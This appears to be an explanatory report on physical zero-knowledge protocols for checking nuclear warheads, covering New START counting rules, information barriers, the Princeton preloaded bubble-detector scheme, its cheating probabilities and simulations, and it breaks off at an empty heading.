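# Physical zero-knowledge checks for nuclear warheads and their lessons for AI verification

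## Why a warhead is hard to inspect, and what a zero-knowledge proof is

A physical zero-knowledge protocol is a procedure for checking an object without learning its secrets. Researchers developed it for nuclear arms control. An inspector compares a warhead with one that both sides already accept as genuine, and learns whether the two match but nothing about either design. The name comes from cryptography, where a zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A group from Princeton University and Microsoft Research applied the idea to warheads in 2012, and several laboratories have since tried versions of it on test objects. No treaty uses it yet. Agreements about artificial intelligence raise a similar problem, because a company or a state may have to show what its chips are doing without handing over its models.

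In this report, the host owns the warhead (or the chip, or the data centre), and the inspector checks the host's claims about it. Cryptographers call the host the prover and the inspector the verifier.

### The inspection dilemma

Every nuclear weapon contains radioactive material, so the obvious way to check one is to measure its radiation, but the measurement can also reveal how the weapon is designed. A gamma spectrum, which counts the gamma rays at each energy, depends on the isotopes in the object, their mass and their geometry. Kütt and Glaser (2019) point out in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that all nuclear-weapon states treat the amounts and arrangement of plutonium and highly enriched uranium in a warhead as highly sensitive. An inspector who recorded a good spectrum would know that the object was a warhead,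 but could also begin to work out how to build it.

Hosts have both security and legal reasons to refuse. Design details could help another country build a weapon sooner, or let an adversary model the host's weapons more precisely, as Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*. Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) also forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and a careless inspection could count as such help.

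Yet an inspector who measures nothing has to trust the host. The host could then dismantle fake warheads, known as hoaxes, and keep the real ones in a secret reserve. According to *Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018), worry about leaks had kept warhead authentication out of practical use for more than fifty years.

### What the treaties counted instead

Negotiators avoided the problem by counting delivery vehicles. Silos, submarines and bombers are large and hard to hide, and each can deliver a limited number of warheads, so capping them also roughly limits the number of usable weapons.

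New START, the last treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear arms, followed this approach. It entered into force in February 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The counting rules, which the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* sets out, did not require anyone to examine a warhead. Inspectors could pick a missile at short notice and count its re-entry vehicles, the shells that protect warheads on their way back through the atmosphere. The host could cover the re-entry vehicles as long as inspectors could still count them. A heavy bomber counted as one warhead even though it can carry 16 to 20, because both countries normally keep bomber weapons in storage and an inspector would have found none on the aircraft. The treaty did not limit or track warheads that had been removed from their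 launchers.

Radiation detectors played a small part. Inspectors could use simple neutron counters, mainly to confirm that certain delivery systems carried no nuclear material (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024, *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*). Absence is easy to confirm because a background reading contains no design information.

The approach leaves out shorter-range weapons, warheads in storage and warheads waiting for dismantlement. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American New START negotiators, writes in the foreword to Pomper, Moon and colleagues' *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail* (2024) that the United States has long wanted direct limits on warheads. But she adds that inspections have to be reciprocal, so the US Air Force and Navy have to accept whatever the United States asks of Russian bases. A method that exposes too much about American warheads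 is unacceptable in Washington, however much it might reveal about Russian ones.

There is currently no treaty that would use such a method. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and stopped exchanging data. In September 2025 it offered to keep to the central limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. The United States did not take up the offer, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. For the first time since 1972, no treaty caps strategic nuclear weapons, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, names Russia's war in Ukraine and American concern about China's growing arsenal as key obstacles to extending the treaty.

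The presidents of China, Russia and the United States discussed nuclear weapons in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" in a joint text, published in full in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), but it contains no limits or inspections. In December, the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reported that there were still no negotiations in any format.

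The Federation of American Scientists thinks it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will work on each other's territory any time soon, and proposes that states rely on satellites and other remote sensing for now. That could work for silos and bombers, but it does not help distinguish a warhead in a closed container from a hoax. Any treaty that limited the warheads themselves would therefore bring back the inspection dilemma.

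### Attributes and templates

If the host does allow a measurement, the two sides have to agree on what counts as a pass. There are two established ways to do this.

Under the attribute approach they choose a few properties that are not secret and check whether the item has them. The Trilateral Initiative, in which Russia, the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way to monitor material from weapons programmes, is the best-known example. Its participants settled on three questions. Is there plutonium in the container? Does it hold at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as plutonium for weapons does? Is the mass above an agreed minimum? Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recalls that they had first looked for a measurement that could not pick up anything classified, and found none. (Thomas Shea ran the IAEA's side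 of the project.)

Passing on those questions falls well short of proving that the object is a warhead, and the Trilateral participants had decided not to try to establish that the items were warheads or parts of warheads. The approach also has a more general weakness, which Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) explain in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. Once the thresholds are fixed, the host knows exactly which kinds of cheating will pass. If the agreed minimum were two kilograms of plutonium and the real weapon held three, the host could keep back a kilogram from every item and never fail a test. It is also hard to find properties that are both meaningful and harmless to disclose.

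The template approach avoids such thresholds. The inspector measures a reference item that both sides already accept as genuine, then compares every other item with it. An item fails if it differs significantly from the reference, even in a way nobody anticipated. The comparison can therefore distinguish one type of warhead from another and detect missing material. Kütt and Glaser add that this approach can work with simpler detectors and take minutes rather than the hours that attribute measurements take.

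A drawback of the template method is that the recorded fingerprint of a real warhead is as secret as the warhead itself, so somebody has to store it safely between inspections. The method is also only as reliable as the reference item, which the inspector might, for instance, pick at random from deployed missiles. Hosts have so far preferred the attribute method, partly because it requires no classified object or record before the inspection starts. For deep cuts in arsenals, though, Glaser and colleagues consider templates the better choice, and most of the zero-knowledge proposals build on them.

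### Information barriers

In their traditional form, both approaches need a machine, called an information barrier, that handles secret data. It takes a full measurement of the warhead, analyses the result inside a closed box and displays only a pass or a fail, for example with a green or red light.

Such a box has to satisfy a host and an inspector who do not trust each other. The host needs *certification*, meaning assurance that the device is safe near a warhead and cannot leak secrets. The inspector needs *authentication*, meaning assurance that the light reflects a real measurement and that the host has not rigged the device. Each need would be manageable on its own, but together they create a conflict over who has custody of the device. To certify it, the host wants to take it apart, preferably alone, which would be an ideal opportunity to tamper with it. To authenticate it, the inspector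 would like to take it away after the measurement and examine it, but the host will not release it because it has processed secrets by then.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015), in *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, report that participants in barrier projects usually end up assuming the host will supply the equipment. Certification is then fairly simple, but authentication is extremely difficult.

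Vavrek and colleagues devised attacks that an inspector might face. In one, hidden code checks the clock and duplicates a random tenth of the gamma-ray counts during the hours of the inspection. The host can then present a warhead with a tenth of its fissile material removed, and the count still comes out right. They placed the code in a general-purpose software library that the measurement program loads as it runs, so checking the program's own source code would not have revealed it. Their countermeasure feeds the device the same random sequence of settings before and after the host has had it, then compares the outputs. This detected the tampering in a laboratory set-up, but they still call authentication an open problem.

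If the inspector supplies the barrier, the host has reason to distrust it. A dishonest barrier could use its sequence of passes and fails to transmit information other than the agreed result. Each pass or fail carries one bit, so an inspection of 25 items could leak up to 25 bits. Philippe and colleagues think the host could deal with this by running the inspection, sealing the results, testing the barrier to destruction, and releasing the results only once it is satisfied. They regard this approach as more promising than people often assume, but warn that a barrier both sides trust at the same time "may be an elusive goal".

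Experience supports the warning. In 2007, Britain and Norway began to build a barrier together, the first such effort between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their device checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 exceeds a threshold, and in 2012 the team tested it on real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two governments, describes the device as capable of confirming weapons-grade plutonium in a laboratory. The governments had not settled how to interpret a pass or a fail from an unknown object in the field. Their 2010 exercise suggests why that is difficult. The team playing the host would not discuss how it had built the containers, and the inspectors could not judge whether a radiation detector could be fooled. Kütt and Glaser concluded in 2019 that after thirty years of work nobody had demonstrated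 a barrier that met both requirements.

Modern electronics cause much of the difficulty. The chips in a typical barrier have millions of components around 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve, so neither side can rule out a hidden circuit. One response is to use cruder parts. Kütt and Glaser built a barrier around an Apple IIe, whose 1970s processor has about 4,200 transistors and has been completely mapped by hobbyists. Kowitt and colleagues went further and removed digital electronics from the measurement chain. Their circuit has about 500 ordinary analog parts, and raw detector signals pass through only 15 of them. In a test, it could distinguish highly enriched uranium, used as the genuine item, from depleted uranium, used as the hoax. This design leaves far less to check for tampering, but the check is still necessary, and Kowitt's group leaves open how the parties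 would certify the parts and what they would do about the detector, the cables and the neutron source.

### Interactive proofs and zero knowledge

The zero-knowledge approach instead aims never to record the secret in any instrument, so that nobody has to guard it afterwards and the inspector can look at all the data.

An ordinary proof usually explains why a claim is true as well as convincing the reader that it is. Writing 91 = 7 × 13, for example, proves that 91 is not a prime number but also reveals its factors. In the 1980s the cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed that a proof could convince without explaining. Their proofs are *interactive*, meaning that the verifier puts random challenges to the prover, who has to answer each one. A prover with a false claim will probably get caught. More rounds can raise the verifier's confidence, but never to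 complete certainty.

Such a proof needs three properties, which carry over to warheads as follows:

- *Completeness*: a genuine item passes with high probability.
- *Soundness*: a hoax fails with high probability, even when the host does everything it can to cheat.
- *Zero knowledge*: from an honest host, the inspector learns nothing except that the claim is true.

The last of these can be defined exactly. Let *X* stand for the secret details of an object and *Y* for everything the inspector observes. Philippe and colleagues call a physical proof *perfect* zero knowledge if *Y* has the same probability distribution for every *X* that satisfies the claim. Two very different warheads that both meet the claim would then produce the same readings with the same frequencies, so no amount of analysis could recover the design from them. Even objects built from the same blueprint vary slightly, so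 a looser version, *statistical* zero knowledge, allows the distributions to differ as long as nobody could tell them apart statistically.

A perfect information barrier would also meet this definition, because it would show the same green light for every genuine warhead. It would act as what cryptographers call a trusted third party, which sees both sides' secrets and reports only the answer. The objection to barriers is that no such party exists and engineers have not managed to build one.

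### The marbles and the buckets

Glaser and colleagues explain their proposal with a small example. Alice has two bags of marbles and wants to show Bob that they hold the same number, without letting him know what the number is. (Alice is the host, and the marbles stand for counts in a radiation detector.)

Alice first sets out ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles into both buckets. Bob chooses nine of the pairs and checks that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then pours one bag into each bucket of the tenth pair, which nobody has looked into, and Bob counts the marbles in each bucket. If the totals are equal, he accepts.

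Say the bags are in fact unequal, with 100 marbles in one and 90 in the other. If Alice has filled all her buckets honestly, the final totals differ by ten and she fails. To pass, she has to rig a pair in advance by putting ten extra marbles into the bucket meant for the smaller bag, and she needs Bob to leave that very pair closed. He does so with a probability of 1 in 10. Rigging more pairs does not help her, because Bob opens all but one and would be certain to find a rigged pair among the nine. So her best chance of getting away with it is

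P(escape) = 1/10,

or 1/*m* if she sets out *m* pairs. With fresh buckets and a fresh choice each time, *k* rounds bring it down to (1/10)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is 1 in 1,000 after three.

This works only if Bob makes a *delayed choice*, picking at random after Alice has filled every bucket. If he always left the last pair closed, she could rig that pair and pass every time. Alice must also be unable to change the buckets once he has picked. A *commitment* is a sealed statement, physical or digital, that its maker cannot change later and that others cannot read until somebody opens it. The covered buckets are a physical commitment to ten pairs of numbers.

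Bob sees a total, which is the random number plus the number of marbles in a bag. Suppose he already suspects that each bag holds either 100 marbles or 110, and that Alice drew her number evenly from 1 to 10,000. The total then lies between 101 and 10,100 if the bags hold 100 marbles, and between 111 and 10,110 if they hold 110. Any total from 111 to 10,100 is equally likely in both cases, so Bob can tell them apart only if the total falls outside that range. The chance of that is 1 in 1,000. Alice can make it as small as she likes by drawing her number from a wider range, so the example has statistical zero knowledge.

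A counter that wraps round removes even that remainder. A *one-time pad* is a set of random values, used only once, that someone adds to a secret so that the sum looks random to anyone without the pad. On a counter that runs from 0 to 7 and then starts again, a pad value of 5 and a secret value of 4 give a reading of 1. Because all eight pad values are equally likely, any other secret value would give a reading of 1 just as often.

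The protection covers Alice only if she is honest. If she brings unequal bags and Bob catches the mismatch in the last pair, he sees two totals that differ by ten and learns something about the bags that she wanted to hide. This gives the host of a real warhead inspection an extra reason not to cheat. But an honest host can also make mistakes. A misaligned object or a fault in the radiation source would leave a difference in the data, much as a few spilled marbles would. Philippe and colleagues therefore suggest adding a commitment to the last step, so that the host can make sure no mistake has leaked information.

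## The Princeton protocol and its preloaded detectors

For warheads, Glaser and colleagues replaced the bags of marbles with a beam of neutrons and the buckets with neutron detectors. Neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV) pass through an object and strike an array of detectors behind it. Thick or dense parts let fewer neutrons through, so the counts form a radiograph, much like an X-ray image. Neutrons this energetic can penetrate heavy metal, so a good radiograph of a warhead would show its internal layout, which the host cannot let anyone see. The protocol therefore compares the radiographs of two objects without recording either in readable form.

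In the group's 2012 design, each detector starts from a random value and keeps only part of its count. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Nature*, 2014), the host instead preloads each detector so that a genuine item brings it to a total both sides already know.

### The 2012 version: three bits of each count

Suppose a detector registers 137,531 neutrons. In binary, with spaces to separate three groups of digits, the number is

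000100001 100 100111011

The 2012 design keeps only the middle three binary digits. It drops the last nine because they are mostly noise, since a count of this size varies by roughly its square root, about 371, from one measurement to the next. It also drops the first nine, which would reveal information about the warhead's design. The remaining digits form a counter that runs from 0 to 7, advancing one step every 512 neutrons and returning to 0 every 4,096. After 137,531 neutrons, the counter has completed 33 cycles and reads 100 in binary, which is 4.

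Before the inspection, the host sets up two detector arrays with identical random values, pixel by pixel. Say one pixel starts at 5 in both arrays. One array then goes behind the reference item, which adds 4, and the counter wraps:

(5 + 4) mod 8 = 1

The inspector sees a 1. The starting values act as a one-time pad, so she will find only random numbers however long she studies the whole array.

The other array goes behind the inspected item. If the item is genuine, the same pixel in this array also ends up at about 1, and subtracting one array from the other cancels the random starting values. Because the counter is circular, readings of 7 and 0 are one step apart. Noise alone can move a pixel by a step, so even a genuine item leaves a faint random pattern of differences. Missing plutonium would leave a patch of larger differences.

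A difference of exactly 4,096 neutrons at a pixel would go undetected because the counter wraps around, though a hoax would have to achieve this across the whole image to benefit. Fisch, Freund and Naor (2014), in *Physical Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Physical Properties*, prevent this by having the counter wrap only above the largest count that could occur.

Their paper is also the first formal analysis of the protocol. The bucket version has a small leak, so it is statistical zero knowledge at best, and they put a general bound on that leak. If the bags hold at most *n* marbles and Alice draws her random number from *N* possible values, the leak is at most *n*/*N* per round, and it builds up as she repeats the proof.

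Buckets can achieve perfect zero knowledge with some extra work. Suppose each bag holds fewer than ten marbles. Alice puts a random number of marbles from 0 to 9 into each bucket of a "low" pair, and ten more than that into each bucket of a "high" pair. She shows the pair whose totals, with the bags added, fall between 10 and 19, and destroys the other. If each bag holds 4 marbles and her random number is 7, she shows the low pair, with 11 in each bucket. If her number is 3, the low buckets would total only 7 each, so she shows the high pair, with 17 in each. Every total from 10 to 19 is equally likely, whatever the bags hold. A counter that wraps round has the same effect without the spare buckets.

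But that counter brings back a smaller version of the information-barrier problem. Fisch and colleagues point out that the inspector cannot trust a counter supplied by the host to give correct values, while the host has to worry that one supplied by the inspector secretly stores the full counts. They let the host supply it and the inspector test it at random moments with known inputs. Even in the best case, a cheating host gets through a round with a probability of up to 4 in 5, so it takes 14 rounds to push the chance of escaping detection below 5 percent.

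### The 2014 version: topping up to an agreed total

The Princeton group responded by removing the electronics from the detectors. In June 2013, Glaser, Barak and Goldston, in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, proposed bubble detectors, tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A neutron with enough energy can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. Exposing the tube again adds more bubbles. If the tube works as intended, nobody can tell afterwards which bubbles came from which exposure.

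Bubbles accumulate and do not wrap round to zero, so this version hides the count differently. The two sides agree on a total, *N*<sub>max</sub>, which is the number of bubbles a detector would collect with nothing in the beam. For each position, the host works out how many bubbles the genuine item should produce, *N*<sub>exp</sub>, and preloads the detector with the rest:

*N*<sub>pre</sub> + *N*<sub>exp</sub> = *N*<sub>max</sub>

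Suppose *N*<sub>max</sub> is 1,000 and the reference item lets through enough neutrons to form 400 bubbles in the detector at one position. The host preloads that detector with 600. Where the item is thinner and 700 bubbles would form, the host preloads 300. After the exposure, every detector in the array holds about 1,000 bubbles. The preloads form a negative of the radiograph, so adding the radiograph itself produces a uniform grey image.

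The marble story changes accordingly in the group's 2014 paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control*. Alice has two cups with *X* marbles each, where *X* is at most 100, and prepares two buckets with 100 − *X* marbles each. Bob decides which cup goes into which bucket and then counts 100 marbles in both buckets, whatever the value of *X*.

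The drawback of this simplicity is that a 2014 preload, unlike a random starting value from the 2012 version, must be kept as secret as the warhead, because anyone who reads it can subtract it from *N*<sub>max</sub> and recover the radiograph. The inspector therefore can't open a spare set to check that the host filled it honestly, the way Bob checked nine of his ten pairs of buckets. To catch a cheating host, she relies on being free to choose which detectors go with which item.

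Goldston and colleagues (2014), in *Zero-knowledge warhead verification*, found that pieces of zirconium should also work in place of bubbles. Fast neutrons make zirconium radioactive, and the activity serves as the count. Their preferred reaction responds only to neutrons above 12.1 MeV, and its product has a half-life of 3.27 days, long enough to hold a preload until the inspection. They also detected another radioactive zirconium isotope in their samples, which they say would require a special preloading procedure, presumably because two isotopes decaying at different rates would show how much of the activity was older than the inspection.

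*Real-Time Zero-Knowledge-Protocol Radiography for Warhead Verification*, a later proposal by Goldston, Gläser and colleagues, does without preloaded detectors. It optically combines a negative printed on a transparent sheet with the live image from a screen that glows where neutrons strike it. A related system at Sandia National Laboratories compares two items through a patterned mask. Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) tested it in twenty laboratory trials, described in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging*. The system raised alarms for non-matching items about as often as their model predicted.

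### An inspection, step by step

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes how an inspection with bubble detectors could run. The account below adds some details from the 2013 design.

1. The inspector picks a reference item, for instance from a deployed missile, and the host declares other items that it says are identical. Counting the reference there are *n* items. They travel to the inspection site in sealed containers under chain of custody.
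2. The two sides agree on *N*<sub>max</sub> and on the statistical test. A higher *N*<sub>max</sub> makes the comparison more sensitive, but the exposure takes longer and a detector can hold only so many bubbles.
3. The host supplies a batch of detectors with a record of how efficiently each one responds. The inspector chooses which to use and may take the others home to check those records.
4. In private, the host takes radiographs of its own warheads from many angles and at several neutron energies. For each combination it prepares *n* sets of preloaded detectors, all of which should be negatives of the same image.
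5. The inspector names an angle and an energy. The host brings out the *n* sets for that combination, with opaque covers over the bubbles.
6. The inspector assigns the sets to the items at random.
7. The host exposes each item to the beam. Both sides measure the neutron output with their own instruments, so that the inspector knows a real measurement is taking place and that the dose is the agreed one.
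8. They uncover the detectors, count the bubbles and apply the test. It asks whether all the counts could be random draws from one distribution with a mean of *N*<sub>max</sub>.
9. The inspector picks some of the used detectors for a recheck. High pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a fresh exposure shows whether the detectors respond as the host's records say they should.

The parties can repeat the last five steps at the same angle and energy or at different ones.

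By step 6, the items are in sealed containers and the covered detectors physically commit the host to a set of preloads, so the inspector makes her assignment after the host can no longer change either. Step 9 would be impossible with an ordinary information barrier, because the host has to keep it. After an honest inspection, the inspector can examine the bubble detectors as closely as she likes without learning anything secret, as long as she cannot measure the radioactivity that the neutrons left in them. Philippe's group states this exception explicitly, because the zero-knowledge argument covers only the bubble counts.

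In step 4 the host uses warheads other than the reference item, because the reference is the only item the inspector trusts at this point, and she could no longer trust it if the host took it away for private measurements. Preparing the detectors could be laborious. With ten items, ten angles and three energies, the host would have to prepare 300 sets, most of which the inspector might never ask for.

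Goldston's *Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Verification of Arms Reduction Treaties* describes the start of the process a little differently. The inspector picks *M* warheads from the deployed stock and the host adds *N* from storage, all for dismantlement. The task is then to show that all *M* + *N* are the same.

### Why the noise reveals nothing

Even if every detector in the array had the right average count, the variation in its counts could leak information. Suppose the host could put exactly 600 bubbles into a detector every time, and the genuine item then added 400 on average. The mean total would be 1,000, as agreed. But only the item's contribution would vary, with a standard deviation of √400 = 20, whereas an ordinary count averaging 1,000 has a standard deviation of √1,000, or about 32. An inspector with enough readings from that position could square the standard deviation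 she observed and get 400, the number the host was trying to hide.

The preload therefore has to be noisy as well, and in the right way. Counts of independent random events that occur at a constant rate follow a *Poisson distribution*, whose variance is equal to its mean. Neutron counts behave like this. Let *T* be the number of bubbles that the item adds, with secret mean *μ*, and let *P* be the preload, with mean *N*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*. If both are Poisson and independent of each other, the probability that they add up to *k* is

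Pr(*P* + *T* = *k*) = Σ<sub>*j*=0…*k*</sub> [e<sup>−(*N*<sub>max</sub>−*μ*)</sup> (*N*<sub>max</sub> − *μ*)<sup>*j*</sup> / *j*!] × [e<sup>−*μ*</sup> *μ*<sup>*k*−*j*</sup> / (*k* − *j*)!]

The two exponentials multiply to e<sup>−*N*<sub>max</sub></sup>. By the binomial theorem, the remaining terms add up to (*N*<sub>max</sub> − *μ* + *μ*)<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!, so

Pr(*P* + *T* = *k*) = e<sup>−*N*<sub>max</sub></sup> *N*<sub>max</sub><sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

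This is a Poisson distribution with mean *N*<sub>max</sub>, which does not depend on *μ*. In the example, the 600 now varies by about 24 and the 400 by 20, which combine in quadrature to the expected 32. The host gets the right kind of noise automatically by preloading the detectors with real neutrons.

The inspector could have produced the same readings with a random number generator before the inspection. Philippe and colleagues therefore argue that she learns nothing from the readings. The ideal protocol thus meets their 2015 definition of perfect zero knowledge.

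Real inspections would fall somewhat short of perfect zero knowledge, partly because the host knows *μ* only from its own measurements. If the host based every preload on a single radiograph, the random errors in that radiograph would produce the same faint pattern in every inspection, and the inspector could eventually collect enough data to see it. The host can make this error as small as it likes by averaging enough radiographs. It can do less about differences between individual warheads, so the realistic aim is statistical zero knowledge, with deviations too small to detect in the number of measurements the treaty allows.

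### How likely a cheating host is to escape

When one item is the reference and the other is a hoax, the host knows what both look like and can prepare one negative of each. If the inspector puts each negative behind its own item, both images come out uniform and the hoax passes. If she swaps them, neither image is uniform. She chooses at random, so the host is caught half the time, provided the measurements are sensitive enough to show any mismatch. The host cannot improve its chances by preparing two negatives of the reference item, because one of them would always end up behind the hoax.

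If the inspector makes a fresh choice each round, a cheating host's chance of escaping detection falls to (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup> after *k* rounds. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, so the inspector has about a 97 percent chance of catching the host.

Testing many items together is more efficient. Let *β* be the probability that an item passes even though its negative does not match. Suppose that *s* of the *n* items are hoaxes. If the number of hoax negatives is anything other than *s*, at least one item must meet the wrong negative, and the host escapes with a probability of at most *β*. So it does better to prepare exactly *s* of them. There are C(*n*, *s*) ways to choose which *s* items receive the hoax negatives, and only one of these gives every item the right kind. The chance of escape is then at most

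1/C(*n*, *s*) + *β*(1 − 1/C(*n*, *s*))

This is largest when C(*n*, *s*) is smallest, which happens with a single hoax or with *n* − 1 of them. In both cases C(*n*, *s*) = *n*, and the bound becomes

P(escape) ≤ 1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten items and *β* = 0.1, the host's chance of escaping detection is 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.19. For 26 items and a measurement that never misses a mismatch (*β* = 0), it is 1/26, or about 4 percent. In their 2015 paper, Philippe and colleagues give the same result as the chance of getting caught, which is 96 percent for a host that hides one fake among 25 items, all compared with a genuine one.

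Under this formula, a host that replaces all 25 declared warheads with hoaxes runs no greater risk of being caught than one that replaces a single warhead, since in either case just one negative has to be matched to the right item. Replacing half the warheads would be far riskier. With ten items and five hoaxes, there are 252 ways to hand out the negatives, and only one hides the cheating. Philippe's group therefore assumes that a cheating host would replace everything except the reference item.

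A 0.19 chance in one round is not small, though they suggest it may be enough to deter a host. A second round with fresh preloads and a fresh assignment would reduce it to about 0.04. The bound is also cautious, because a wrong assignment always creates at least two mismatches, and the host needs them all to pass.

If the test wrongly rejects a genuine item in a fraction *α* of cases, extra rounds also mean more false alarms for an honest host, so the parties have to agree on a procedure for retesting. The scheme works only if a genuine item passes more often than a cheating host escapes detection, which requires *β* < 1 − *αn*/(*n* − 1).

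A cleverer host could preload every detector halfway between the two negatives instead of guessing the assignment. Suppose the genuine item adds 400 bubbles at some position and the hoax adds 460. With a preload of 570 in both detectors, the totals come to about 970 and 1,030, each only one standard deviation from the agreed 1,000. The inspector's random choice doesn't expose this strategy because the two sets are the same. Using more neutrons does help, since the discrepancy grows in proportion to their number and the noise only with its square root, but she needs four times as many to make up for halving the discrepancy. Philippe's group relies on retesting to detect this strategy.

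The weak point in the calculation is *β*. Sliding a component along the beam hardly changes its shadow, so a hoax can look genuine from one direction and quite different from another. The bound assumes that for every significant difference there is some combination of angle and energy at which the hoax passes with a probability of at most *β*. The inspector does not know which combination that is, so she is allowed to choose several and try them. The 0.19 comes from an illustrative value of *β*. The value for a real warhead and a competent hoax has to come from experiments, because the cryptography does not determine it.

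### What a failed test gives away

If the host cheats and is unlucky with the assignment, the data will contain a difference that the inspector is entitled to see, as with the unequal bags of marbles.

In the extreme case, the hoax is an empty container. It stops no neutrons, so it produces the full 1,000 bubbles in every detector, and its negative is a set of blank tubes. If the inspector puts those blank tubes behind the reference item, they record its radiograph directly, with, say, 400 bubbles in one place and 700 in another. A better hoax would leave a fainter image, but that image would still depend on the secret design. The Princeton group counts this risk as a deterrent, and it could well deter a state that values its design secrets more than a few hidden warheads.

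*Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise* (Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, 2015) warned that misalignment or a wrong neutron dose carries the same risk for an honest host. The host would like to check the detectors privately before handing them over, but a private check would give it a chance to alter them.

*A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), a set of slides for a talk at Los Alamos, sketches two solutions. In one, the parties photograph the detectors on film without looking at them and leave the film undeveloped. The host then examines the detectors in private. If they show only *N*<sub>max</sub> and its noise, the host releases them, and the inspector compares them with the photographs to check that nothing has changed. In the other, the host analyses a share of the detectors in private and lets the inspector read the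 rest if that share looks clean.

The 2013 design already included a simpler precaution, which is that the host can shuffle the detectors before anyone reads them. The group's proposed statistical tests still work because they use only the distribution of counts, and an inspector who finds a small discrepancy does not learn where in the warhead it lies. But she can no longer use the pattern in the image as evidence. Several suspicious detectors next to each other are stronger evidence of a missing part than the same number scattered across the array.

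### What the simulations found

All the results in the 2012 and 2014 papers come from computer simulations. The group used MCNP, a standard program that follows neutrons one at a time through a model of the apparatus.

The 2012 simulation used a simplified plutonium pit, the core of a warhead, in a steel storage drum. The source emitted ten billion neutrons at 14 MeV, about a minute's output for the generator the group planned to use. The comparison covered 22 × 22 pixels with three bits each. It showed a difference when 800 grams of plutonium were removed, when plutonium dioxide containing the same amount of plutonium replaced the metal, and when lead replaced the plutonium. When the objects matched, it showed only noise.

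For the preloaded version, the group switched to the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that weapons laboratories use to calibrate imaging equipment. It is 18.9 centimetres across and contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material. In the 2013 simulation, the group placed it in front of 367 bubble detectors with an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,000, then replaced all the tungsten with lead. The counts for the altered object shifted upwards, and many of the suspicious readings were next to one another.

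Glaser and colleagues also worked out how many detectors an inspector would need to notice that change. They set each statistical test to wrongly reject 5 percent of genuine items. The most effective test used the average squared distance of the counts from *N*<sub>max</sub>, which should equal *N*<sub>max</sub> for Poisson counts. With 60 to 65 detectors, it missed fewer than 1 percent of the altered objects. Other standard tests needed up to 150 detectors to do as well.

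Smaller changes are much harder to detect than swapping all the tungsten. In the 2014 workshop paper, the group replaced 7 percent of the tungsten with lead in one part of the object. An *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,000 had been enough to detect the large substitutions, but detecting this one with 95 percent probability could take 32,000. Random variation falls from about 3 percent of the count at 1,000 bubbles to about 0.6 percent at 32,000. A single bubble detector might hold between a few thousand and a few tens of thousands of counts, so an inspector looking for small diversions might have to expose several detectors in turn.

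The figures for the *Nature* paper lie between these. According to Glaser and Goldston's slides, the simulated detectors responded only to neutrons above 10 MeV, and *N*<sub>max</sub> was 5,000 for the comparison in which lead replaced the tungsten rings. Another simulation removed a 36-degree segment of the outer ring, which held 543 grams of tungsten, again about 7 percent. According to the paper's abstract, the calculations distinguished well between intact objects and objects with material missing.

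Those results cover shape and density much better than isotopes, because 14 MeV neutrons pass through weapon-grade and reactor-grade plutonium in nearly the same way. The group planned to add detectors at the side of the object to count neutrons from fission inside it, but did not include them in these simulations.

The 2013 model also left out neutrons that bounce off the walls and return to the detectors. In a real inspection, the parties would have to minimize these neutrons and make them reproducible. The source would have to deliver the same dose to every item. Each detector would have to respond equally well during the preload and the measurement, which requires close control of its temperature, and the preloaded bubbles would have to show no visible aging in between. Glaser and colleagues expected to meet these conditions but said they still had to demonstrate the techniques. The group's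 2016 experiment was a first attempt, with seven bubble detectors and blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead.

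## The 2016 experiment with bubble detectors

Sébastien Philippe, then a graduate student, and colleagues ran the experiment at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and published the results in September 2016. Philippe built the apparatus and took the measurements, and Francesco d'Errico of Yale and the University of Pisa developed the detectors. The team tested whether a genuine item brings every preloaded detector to the agreed total, with no more noise than the theory allows, and whether an altered item gives a noticeably different result.

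### How a bubble detector works

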